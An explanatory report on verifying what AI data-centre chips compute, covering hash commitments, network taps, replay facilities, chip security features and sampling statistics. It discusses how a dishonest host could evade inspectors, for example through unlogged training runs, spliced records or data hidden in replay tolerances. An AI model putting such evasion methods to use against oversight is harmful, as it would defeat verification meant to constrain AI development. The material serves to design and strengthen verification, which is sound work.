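# Verifying what AI computing power is used for when access is partial or staged

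## What inspectors must establish and what access they may get

Verifying the use of computing power means checking whether a data centre's computers have done what their operator reports. Governments may want such checks when they set rules for powerful AI systems, and rival states may want them before they accept limits on their own AI industries. The operator, or host, can be a company or a state. The inspector, which can be a regulator, an international agency or a private auditor, checks the host's claims. Technical papers call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".

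Most proposals start from computing power because the other ingredients of AI are harder to monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. But counting chips is much easier than finding out what they compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, though five years of serious effort could change that.

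### The computers and their work

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. A data centre is a building that houses these chips and their power supply, cooling and cables. A cluster is a set of chips that work together, and one data centre may hold several clusters.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, chips run examples through the model, measure its errors, adjust the weights and repeat, often for months. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of the same process on an existing model, and it counts as training here because it changes the weights. Inference uses the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions, without changing the weights. Training and inference consist largely of the same arithmetic, so the same chip can do either. It can also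 run scientific simulations unrelated to AI.

The size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 times 0.2.

A hash commitment binds a host to one version of a file without revealing its contents. A standard formula turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, the hash. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. If the inspector stores the hash today and asks for the file next year, recalculating the hash will show whether the host has altered the file. The hash cannot show that the file was accurate to begin with, because the host could have committed to a false log.

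Suppose a host declares that its site of 100,000 AI chips does only inference. That size is realistic, since *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring equipment designed for data centres with about that many chips or more. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the whole site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days.

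### What "inference only" asserts

The host's short declaration contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is how much computing the chips did, which is limited by the number of chips and their rated speed. The second is whether the work was training or inference. The third is which model, code and data were involved. The fourth, implied by the word "only", is that nothing else ran.

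An agreement need not require inspectors to check all of these. If it only forbids training at the site, they must establish how much computing was done, what kind of work it was, and that the host did no other kind, but they may not need to know which model the host was running. If it requires every model in use to have passed a safety test, they must also establish that the model on the chips is the one that passed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers some of this possible now or soon, including checks on the amount of computing power, its division between training and inference, and the origin of training data.

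Inspectors could not verify what a host uses its computing power for just by testing its public chatbot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Testing public products reveals nothing about models that the host uses privately. A dishonest host might recognise the inspectors' questions and answer them with a different model. And a model's answers do not show its training history.

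### Correct declarations and complete ones

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into four subgoals. Applied to the example site, they are:

- 1A: verify that the declared work took place as the host described it. The inference that the host reports must really have produced the reported outputs, with the reported model.
- 1B: verify that the declared work obeys the rules. A host might honestly report a model that lacks a required approval.
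- 2A: verify that the declared chips did no undeclared work. None of the 100,000 may have spent the month on training.
- 2B: verify that the host has no undeclared chips that it could use for a violation, whether in another room of the same building or at a secret site.

Subgoal 1A is about whether a declaration is correct, while subgoals 2A and 2B are about whether it is complete. An entirely correct declaration can still leave out important information.

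Suppose 90,000 of the chips serve customers and are logged accurately, while the other 10,000 train a new model and are not logged. The inspector checks 3,200 log entries chosen at random. If a fraction *p* of the entries were false, *k* random checks would find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would expose misreporting in one record out of a thousand with about 96% confidence, however large the log. Here every checked entry passes, and the inspector can rightly conclude that the log is accurate. Meanwhile, the hidden training run has performed about 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days. No amount of sampling from the log could have found this run, because the log has no entries for it.

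Some instruments address only one of the two problems. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses an inspector who uses a trustworthy electricity meter to check whether undeclared work could be hidden behind the declared work. The analysis has to assume that the declared work ran, because a meter cannot confirm it. Confirming it takes a separate method, such as replay (running a recorded computation again).

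Nuclear inspectors have made the same distinction for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024, 137 states had in force both a comprehensive agreement with the agency and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material.

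Strength on one subgoal does not compensate for weakness on another. If an inspector would catch a false log 95% of the time but an unlogged training run only 30% of the time, a host that wants to cheat will leave the run out of the log, and the chance of catching it will be about 30%. Baker and colleagues note that a host could also combine a little undeclared work at a declared site with a few undeclared chips elsewhere, keeping each violation too small to attract notice. They therefore suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the threshold for the agreement as a whole.

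### Why absence is hard to prove

A state can prove it has a certain AI capability by demonstrating it, but, as Harack and colleagues observe, it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. However many laboratories it opens, inspectors can still wonder whether there are others it has not disclosed. "Inference only" is also a negative claim, because it means that no training takes place.

Compute accounting partly solves this problem. A known set of chips can do only so much computation in a month, so the host can reduce the amount that might be hidden by accounting for more of that capacity. If the inspector confirms 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of inference at the example site, out of a possible 10²⁶, then any hidden training that month used at most 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this method to show that it had trained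 no model above a given size. The developer would verify every job it ran and show that the jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

The sum rarely works out this neatly. Chips sit idle when demand is low, and the inspector has to distinguish idle chips from chips doing concealed work. Chips also do more arithmetic than a simple description of the job implies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a training run that the host reports as 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they recalculated some results to save memory. An inspector who relies on the lower figure will find a third of the chips' work unaccounted for and may suspect an honest host. Wrongly trusting a dishonest host is more dangerous, because the host could report recalculation that never happened and use the spare capacity for something else.

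Compute accounting also covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. Progress on subgoal 2B comes partly from tracking hardware. In December 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and lets Nvidia verify each chip's identity and location. This helps an inspector find missing chips, but it doesn't show whether a chip that is where it should be is training a model.

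### What a visitor learns and what a host protects

An inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without an array of tools, according to researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The computations are electrical changes inside sealed chips, and a rack training a model looks like one running a model for customers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that measurements of a chip's electric current can be used to distinguish training from declared inference. Still, Harack and colleagues consider it very difficult to identify the type of workload from hardware data, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

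The most direct evidence therefore lies in the code, the data and the weights, and a host has good reasons to guard all of them. The declarations Baker and colleagues envisage would include model weights, training data, records of use and training code. Anyone who steals the weights has the finished model without having paid to train it, and records of use contain customers' private material. Even modest access can reveal more than the host intended. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out parts of its design. It also warns that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

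The openness that would prove compliance can also make the host less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would learn how his security apparatus worked and use that knowledge to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective checks would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. The tradeoff is mild when a check reveals only the fact being verified, or when the other side's intelligence services already know whatever else it reveals. Even the location of AI chips may be sensitive if an army depends on them.

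A refusal is weak evidence of cheating, because honest and dishonest hosts both have something to protect. It is stronger evidence once the inspector has offered a method that protects the host's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company denies access without adequate justification. Much of the engineering in this field aims to remove that justification. For example, Cankaya and colleagues want a network tap, a device on the data centre's cables, that gives the inspector only hashes and leaves the host no practical way to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand every attack a state could mount.

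### Forms of access

"Access" covers several different things, and a host can be generous with one and strict with another.

| Access to | What the inspector can check | What the host risks |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Number and type of chips, cabling, undeclared equipment | Revealing location and layout to an attacker |
| Network traffic | What enters and leaves the site, or passes between chips | Exposure of customers' data and model outputs |
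| Records | Job logs, electricity use, purchases | Exposure of business and research plans |
| Code and weights | Which model ran and what the software does | Theft of the model |
| Staff | Whether different people's accounts agree | Disclosure of unrelated secrets |
| Time | Work between visits, and doubtful results that need a second test | Cost and delay |
| Right to publish | Whether outsiders can learn of a bad result | Damage to reputation, leaks |

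Deep access of one kind does not make up for a gap in another. An inspector who may read all the code for a single day in June learns what software the site holds then, but little about what ran in March. The outside evaluators who now test models for AI companies are often short of time. Charnock and colleagues mention two organisations that had less than a week with one of Anthropic's models before its release.

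Partial access means the inspector can reach only some of the relevant places, records, code or people. At the example site, an inspector might be able to examine all traffic in and out but never the programs on the chips. The host may still be obliged to grant partial access. Under the standard nuclear agreements, routine inspections cover only certain agreed points in a plant, but the state has no right to keep inspectors away from those points.

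Staged access widens in agreed steps. The inspector of the example site might count chips in the first month, read job logs from the third, and examine code in a secure room only if the logs and the electricity readings disagree. Baker and colleagues sketch a similar sequence for ambiguous findings, which starts with requests for clarification, moves to focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and ends with a demand that the host pause its computers. A host can remove or alter evidence before each step. Hash commitments help inspectors detect changes to the logs. If the host hands over hashes of its logs from the first day, the inspector who gains access in the third month can check that the earlier logs have not been changed since they were hashed.

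Host-granted access is access that the host can refuse, shape or withdraw. By contrast, states without nuclear weapons that sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement give the IAEA the right and the duty to apply its checks to all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. A nuclear-weapon state that concludes an additional protocol chooses which of the measures to include. AI companies are closer to the position of nuclear-weapon states. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments that involve confidential information usually rest on individually negotiated contracts, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. Such access can still be broad, for example if a company opens its logs, code and staff to an auditor for a month but keeps the power to end the arrangement. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and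 colleagues want auditors to be able to detect what a company has withheld, partly through compute accounting, but they consider the top two of their four levels not yet feasible.

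## Designs for recording and replaying a data centre's work

Most current designs grew out of a scheme that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit wanted governments to enforce rules on very large training runs without taking possession of a developer's models or data. Under the scheme, software inside each AI chip occasionally stores a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of each run, including the code, the data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from regular points in the run. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can assemble a large cluster without inspectors knowing.

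An inspector would read the hashes stored on a random sample of chips. For each hash, the host must produce a training record containing weights that match it. The inspector then tests the record by starting from one checkpoint, running the recorded code on the recorded data, and checking whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint. The inspector doesn't have to replay the whole run, because replaying a few random segments is enough to make a false record risky for the host. A large run also leaves hashes on thousands of chips, so inspectors need to examine only a small share of them.

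Replay alone can't show that the host did the work. Baker and colleagues, who build on *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), separate two properties of a good record. It is faithful if running the declared work gives the declared results, and unique if nobody could practically have produced the same record in another way. Replaying randomly chosen segments tests faithfulness well. But a host could join segments from different training runs into one apparent run, and a random sample would probably miss the joins, the only places where the record is false. One defence is to make the initial weights and the order of the training data verifiably random, so that the host can't choose values that suit a forgery. Another is to check at every checkpoint whether the model has memorised the data it supposedly saw most recently, as models tend to do. Baker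 and colleagues consider these defences powerful but heuristic and little tested. Random ordering also fails when a model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

Later designers kept Shavit's hashes, records and replays but changed where the hashes come from. Shavit relied on the host's own chips to log their contents accurately. A state that controls its chip suppliers could interfere with that logging, so several newer designs put separate devices on the cables. They cover inference as well as training, and they send hashes to the inspector during the work instead of leaving them on the chips until an inspection.

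### From a customer's question to the inspector's report

In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap that sits just behind the gateway at the edge of a site, before the internal network that leads to the chips. When a customer of the example site sends the model a question, the question arrives from the internet encrypted, and the gateway decrypts it before it reaches the tap. Everything entering or leaving the chips has to pass through the tap, including the model's answer.

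The tap first cleans up the traffic. Networks carry data in packets, each with some content and a header that holds delivery information. Several header fields can hold almost any number, so a host could use them to signal to someone outside. The tap overwrites those fields with random numbers, sets unused space to zero, and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right customer. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message. Network engineers call a device that does this an active warden.

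The tap then hashes the content of the packets in groups. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets in a group and one token, a word or part of a word, in each packet. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the other 40 tokens fall into the next group. The host has to keep track of which questions and answers each hash covers. Smaller groups produce more hashes to store, but larger groups require more work to be replayed for each check. If a single hash covered a month's traffic, the inspector would need to replay the whole month's work to check it.

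The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host stores the content for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a site of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, for a total of 2 × 10⁸ tokens per second. A common format for chatbot answers wraps each token in about 200 bytes of text, so the site sends out 40 gigabytes per second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold a year's output would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. This estimate is an upper limit, since the host could compress the data or store only the tokens and rebuild the wrapping later.

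The inspector can now pick any stored hash, even months later, and demand the content behind it. Cankaya and colleagues sketch how the host would look up that content but leave the replay to others. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a complete procedure.

The challenge travels over a one-way link into a sealed facility inside the host's own site. The host supplies the content and a manifest, its own list of what each stretch of hashes contains. It also supplies the details needed for replay: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was spread across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Without the right details, a replay might not match the original output even if the host was honest, because a computer rounds numbers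 as it adds them, and adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total.

The facility contains at least three small clusters. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. Each cluster separately confirms that the content matches the hash from the tap, reassembles the question and the answer, and runs the model again. It then checks the reconstructed work against the rules, for example by determining whether the work was inference or training and whether the model is on an approved list. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the facility unless they agree.

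The two sides agree on the report's format in advance. If the host has broken no rules, the report can contain only the hashes that the inspector challenged. If the host has broken a rule, the report can point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The inspector never sees the customer's question or the weights.

Three things can stop the procedure early, and Cankaya treats each differently. The host fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce the content or if the content does not match the hash. If replay gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work or a technical fault may have occurred, so the case needs investigation. If the clusters produce different results, no report goes out and the parties investigate why.

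### How each side checks the other's equipment

The host worries that the tap will leak its data, and the inspector worries that the host has tampered with the tap. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to make one that rival states would accept. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Cankaya and colleagues rely on, found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Saboteurs could alter a chip's design, manufacture or packaging, and nobody could repair the damage after installation.

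Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters instead of such a chip. A splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre so that two receivers get the same signal. The simplest kind is made of fibres with their glass cores fused together. It has no electronics or software, and both sides can inspect it with a microscope. A splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes gives the host a copy of what the inspector receives. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything extra.

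A rigged tap could still hide information in the exact timing or shape of the light pulses. The host therefore puts its own device on the fibre to read the hashes and resend them as new pulses with new timing. The host could then alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's equipment, which checks that the hashes are unchanged. Each processor in the chain belongs to one side, and the other side checks its output.

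The random numbers for the packet headers need similar care. If the host chose them, it could use them to send messages, and so could the inspector. A fixed rule would prevent this, but it would also make the headers predictable, and attackers could then hijack customers' connections. Cankaya and colleagues have the two sides generate the numbers jointly:

1. The host's device and the inspector's device each pick a number at random.
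2. Each gives the other a hash commitment to its number.
3. Both reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's against the commitment.
4. They combine the numbers digit by digit in binary, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match.

If the host picked 1011 and the inspector 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side could change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is unpredictable if at least one of them chose at random. The devices prepare large batches of these numbers and use them in strict order, which avoids delays and lets both sides check that the tap inserts the right one.

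Replay raises the same problem of trust, because running a large model quickly takes AI chips that are too complex for either side to certify. Cankaya proposes that each side use a small, simple computer to supervise the fast chips. This computer gives the chips the inputs but not the answer that the host declared, then compares their answer with the declared one. A sabotaged chip therefore cannot just copy the declared answer.

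### What the tap leaves open

Cankaya and colleagues limit their design to the cables between the data centre and the outside world, and assume that guards and sensors prevent any other communication. They do not address what rules the work must obey, how to build the replay facility or how to find undeclared sites. They also do not limit messages hidden in incoming traffic, because customers' questions and files can contain almost anything.

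The tap therefore catches the results of hidden work as they leave the site, but it does not directly prevent the work. If the host of the example site trained a secret model on 10,000 chips, the tap might record nothing unusual during the training. Sending the weights out later would create a large amount of traffic that the declared inference could not explain, and serving customers with the secret model would produce answers that the declared model could not reproduce. But the host could use the model inside the site and send out only a short result, such as a decision or a small piece of code. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that countering it requires separate checks on how busy the chips are.

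They argue that enough successful replays would also give some assurance that the site did no hidden work, because the chips would have had no time for it. As with any compute accounting, this holds only if the declared work uses nearly all of the site's capacity.

The design also leaves a host some room to smuggle out data. If the host's chips do not give exactly repeatable results, replay has to tolerate small differences in a model's answers, and the host could use that tolerance to hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could send out about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the host controls every answer, but the rate is far above what they expect from the other remaining channels, such as faked hardware failures, which would carry only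 about one kilobit a day. The main remedy is to make replay exact, which requires the host to log its settings in full. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that gives exactly repeatable results in a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed.

Nobody has built and tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, whereas the example site would send out 320 gigabits per second under their assumptions. Most of the components do exist in high-speed versions. Other researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits per second with a reprogrammed network switch, and the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months,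 and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. Cankaya's targets for the full system, which are requirements for a useful design rather than forecasts, are deployment within weeks or months and a cost below 10%, ideally below 1%, of that of the hardware under inspection.

Declared training is harder to record than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so the inspector can tap the connections into and out of each such group and capture mostly questions, answers and files. A large training run may use the whole cluster, with chips constantly exchanging partial results at very high speed. The inspector would have to tap the connections into and out of the entire cluster, or tap the internal links as well. Engineers are still testing whether passive splitters work reliably at such speeds.

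### Six layers of verification

Tapping cables requires a lot of cooperation, but other methods require less. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the options by the access they need. National technical means, such as satellite images and customs data, need little or no access to the suspected state. Access-dependent methods, such as inspections of data centres and chip factories, need that state's permission. Hardware-dependent methods, such as chips that report their location or activity, need rules about the hardware.

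Baker and colleagues combine methods into six layers. Ideally, each layer should check both that declared work is correct and that nothing is missing, so that if one fails, the others still provide assurance. The table compares the six layers with the neutral data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues, which the inspector would use together with chip features or network devices. Harack and colleagues estimated the times for new hardware and for the whole scheme, assuming a focused effort.

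| Design | Access from the host | What stays secret | What someone must build | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Chips open to inspection, running approved system software | Models, data and code, if the chips are secure | Better-protected chips, possibly as replacements for existing ones | Several years for new features |
| 2. Network taps | Cables and network equipment | Content of the traffic, which only secure computers analyse | Taps, secure clusters, analysis software | Perhaps several months for hardware |
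| 3. Analog sensors | Power and other sensors near the chips, plus work records for replay | Models and data, which only secure computers analyse | Sensors, secure clusters, better models of chip behaviour | Perhaps several months for hardware |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Regular contact between staff and inspectors | Subjects outside the agreed questions | Reporting channels and protection for staff | Short notice |
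| 5. Interviews | Staff who answer agreed questions | Subjects outside the agreed questions | Little new technology | Short notice |
| 6. National intelligence | None | Whatever the agencies fail to find | Little, for states with strong agencies | Already in use |
| Neutral data centre | Hashes of the work, the data behind them, and hardware inspections | The host's data and the inspector's tests | A jointly secured data centre | A few years for the whole scheme |

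The methods may not be nearly ready, even if the hardware could be built quickly. Baker and colleagues would like some taps to read the traffic between individual chips, which reveals much more about the work than the traffic leaving the building. These connections carry terabytes per second and are often part of the chip package, so manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment. Taps between servers are easier to install, but one that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to work out from those samples whether the chips ran only the declared program.

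Analog sensors measure quantities such as power use and temperature. The inspector uses these measurements to estimate how much computing the chips did, then compares the estimate with the declared work, which the inspector confirms separately by replay. Installing a power meter is much simpler than tapping a fast connection, and one sensor per rack might be enough if the inspector accepts wide margins of error. For small margins, every chip might need its own sensor or tap, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

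The three personnel-based layers depend on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A host would also need staff to deceive the sensors or the taps, so whistleblowers and interviews make the technical layers harder to defeat. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well the personnel-based layers would work alone. A host could restrict a violation to a few loyal employees, and the number it needs will fall as AI takes over engineering work.

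### Evidence from the chips themselves

A chip has direct access to the work that a tap or sensor can only infer from outside. In the on-chip layer, secure boot ensures that each chip starts only with approved system software. When the host loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where the weights and data will be. The system software checks this against what the chip does, then signs a certificate stating which model, data and code produced the result. The chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, to stop the host from deleting inconvenient ones. Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that refuse to run work that breaks the rules, or that slow down unless they regularly receive a licence.

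Confidential computing would let an inspector examine the certificates' underlying data privately. The UK AI Security Institute has already used this technology for confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined.

The designers disagree about how far to trust these features. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could progress rapidly because leading chips already include it. They are much more doubtful about adding new mechanisms, which would take years to design and to spread through the world's stock of chips. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the existing features. Intel reports that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Many such flaws are permanent because nobody can change the hardware after manufacture. Replacing 4 million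 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya wants researchers to stop trying to make general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states can both trust.

How far a chip's existing security features can be relied on depends on the adversary. A company that leases standard chips would find it hard to defeat these features without the manufacturer's help. A state that can direct its chip designers and factories is much better placed to do so. Most of these designs are meant for agreements between such states, so the existing features are better used as one layer among several than as the only source of evidence.

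### The mutually verified data centre

Harack and colleagues want the states in an agreement to jointly build, maintain and secure a neutral data centre that would run sensitive checks without giving any state access to the data. The host's own data centres first produce hash commitments to all their work, including the code and settings. Either the chips make these commitments through confidential computing, or new devices in the network make them from the traffic. The host later encrypts the real data and sends it to the neutral site. Computers there confirm that the data matches the hashes, run the checks and release only the results.

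The inspector can also keep its tests secret, so that the host can't prepare a model to pass them. But the host then has to be sure that a secret test won't extract more than it should, for example parts of the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting a test's output to very little information, such as "pass" or "fail", and restricting which parts of the model the test can read.

An agreement could use both confidential computing and network devices to produce the commitments. Because the two work differently, a flaw in one would not necessarily affect the other. Harack and colleagues believe that off-chip devices could be ready after several months of focused work, partly because making them doesn't require the most advanced chip factories. They still see many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of installing the devices at scale.

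Cankaya's design differs from the system overview mainly in where the checks happen. It puts a replay facility inside each of the host's sites, so sensitive data never leaves, even in encrypted form. However, each facility adds a place where secrets could leak. A single neutral centre would be easier to guard, but the host would have to send its most valuable data to a building it doesn't fully control. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the inspector supplies and secures the computers while the host controls the room around them, including who and what may leave it.

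### Objections and the designers' replies

No device on a cable can detect a data centre that the inspector doesn't know exists. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, with inspections and possibly cameras to confirm where the chips are, but they admit that chips already in circulation would be hard to trace. Chips that need regular licence renewals would soon become useless at a secret site, but whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival's lawful data centres. To avoid this, the host could issue the licences itself from a few known chips while the inspector monitored communication with those chips. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might also find a hidden site, and Harack and colleagues rely on intelligence to limit how much a state can leave out of its declarations. None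 of these methods provides evidence as direct as a tap at a known site.

A host may also object that the replay facility creates a new way to steal its secrets, since the inspector's own computers would process its weights and customers' data there. Cankaya agrees that the danger is serious and notes that even a few leaked bits could matter. But the facility could be as small as three server racks, so the host could guard it much more strictly than an entire data centre. The host also sees every report before the inspector does anything with it and can compare it with the result from its own cluster. The inspector's cluster could still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would block the report and let the inspector learn the bit from its absence. This leak is particularly hard to close, and Cankaya suggests agreeing on a maximum number of such faults and investigating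 if there are more. The draft leaves open how to install the computers securely, how to supply them with power and how much leakage a host should accept.

Even hashes can reveal the content they cover, because an inspector could guess likely content, hash each guess and look for a match. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the inspector could try them all almost immediately. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore put at least ten tokens in each packet or cover about 100 packets with each hash, so that there are far too many possibilities to try.

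Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually eliminate the need for the inspector's computers at the host's site. The host would prove mathematically that the declared model produced the declared answer, without revealing the weights. These proofs are still slow to produce. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. That might be practical for small random samples. But the proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet found an efficient way to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside them.

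The doubts about chip integrity also apply to the verification equipment. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture without adding components or changing its layout, which makes the sabotage nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The system overview proposes using equipment from different suppliers, with different hardware and software, and requiring identical results. An attacker would then have to compromise several machines in compatible ways. This protection is weaker if the machines share a design flaw, and attackers could practise in secret on copies of the equipment. Cankaya therefore also relies on guards, random inspections and the fact that a host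 trying to cheat unnoticed has to succeed every time.

A failed check does not prove that a declaration was false, because a faulty chip or a mistake in the replay software can also cause a mismatch. The agreement would soon collapse if the inspector treated every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a host pass off cheating as malfunction. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. The draft does not specify those steps, which are partly a political question.

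## Mathematical arguments for detecting training without reading the code

A replay facility can rerun only a small part of a large data centre's work, so inspectors have to work out how much they can conclude about the rest from a random sample. Even if every result in the sample matches the records, this shows only that the records are accurate. To show that the recorded work was inference, inspectors also need arguments about how much spare capacity the chips had and how large each piece of work was.

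### The chance of catching a false record

Suppose a share *p* of the host's records is false. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − *p*, so if the inspector picks *k* records independently, they are all true with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The inspector catches the host if at least one of them is false, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate a 96% chance of detection for *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 3,200, because the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%. This holds for a log of any size, but 0.1% of a larger log means more false records. The example site, at 2 × 10⁸ tokens per second, produces about 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens in 30 days. Each token, if chosen from 200,000 possibilities, can carry about 17.6 bits. If the host replaced 0.1% of the tokens with its own data and sent them to an accomplice posing as a customer, it could get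 about 1.1 terabytes out of the building, enough for a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each.

| False share of records | Chance that 3,200 challenges find one | Challenges needed for a 95% chance | Data the false tokens could carry in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | About 300 | 11 terabytes |
| 0.1% | 96% | About 3,000 | 1.1 terabytes |
| 0.01% | 27% | About 30,000 | 110 gigabytes |
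| 0.001% | 3% | About 300,000 | 11 gigabytes |

The inspector should therefore decide how much data would matter and choose *k* to suit. Repeating the check also makes detection more likely. A host that falsifies 0.01% of its records every month has a 27% chance of being caught in any one month, but a 98% chance over a year. Cankaya relies on this when designing against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a host is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain, so a fairly low chance can be enough if the penalty is severe.

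Partial access can undermine each of the formula's three assumptions. One is that every piece of work leaves a record. The taps and guards are meant to ensure this, but the hidden training run on 10,000 unlogged chips left no record.

It also assumes that the inspector picks at random from the whole period, after the host has committed to the records. Suppose the host puts all its false records into three days of the month, and the inspector may see only one randomly chosen day. The chance of catching the host is at most 10%, however many records the inspector checks that day. A predictable choice is worse. Shavit describes an early method for verifying training that used a rule of thumb to decide which segments to replay, and later researchers found ways to forge records that evaded the method.

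Finally, each challenge must expose any false record it hits. If replay detects a false record only half the time, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*/2)ᵏ, and the 96% falls to 80%. Letting the host excuse failed challenges weakens the check more. In 3,200 challenges with *p* = 0.1%, the inspector will hit about three false records on average. If the agreement let the host write off one challenge in a thousand as lost data, the host would have about three excuses and could save them for those records.

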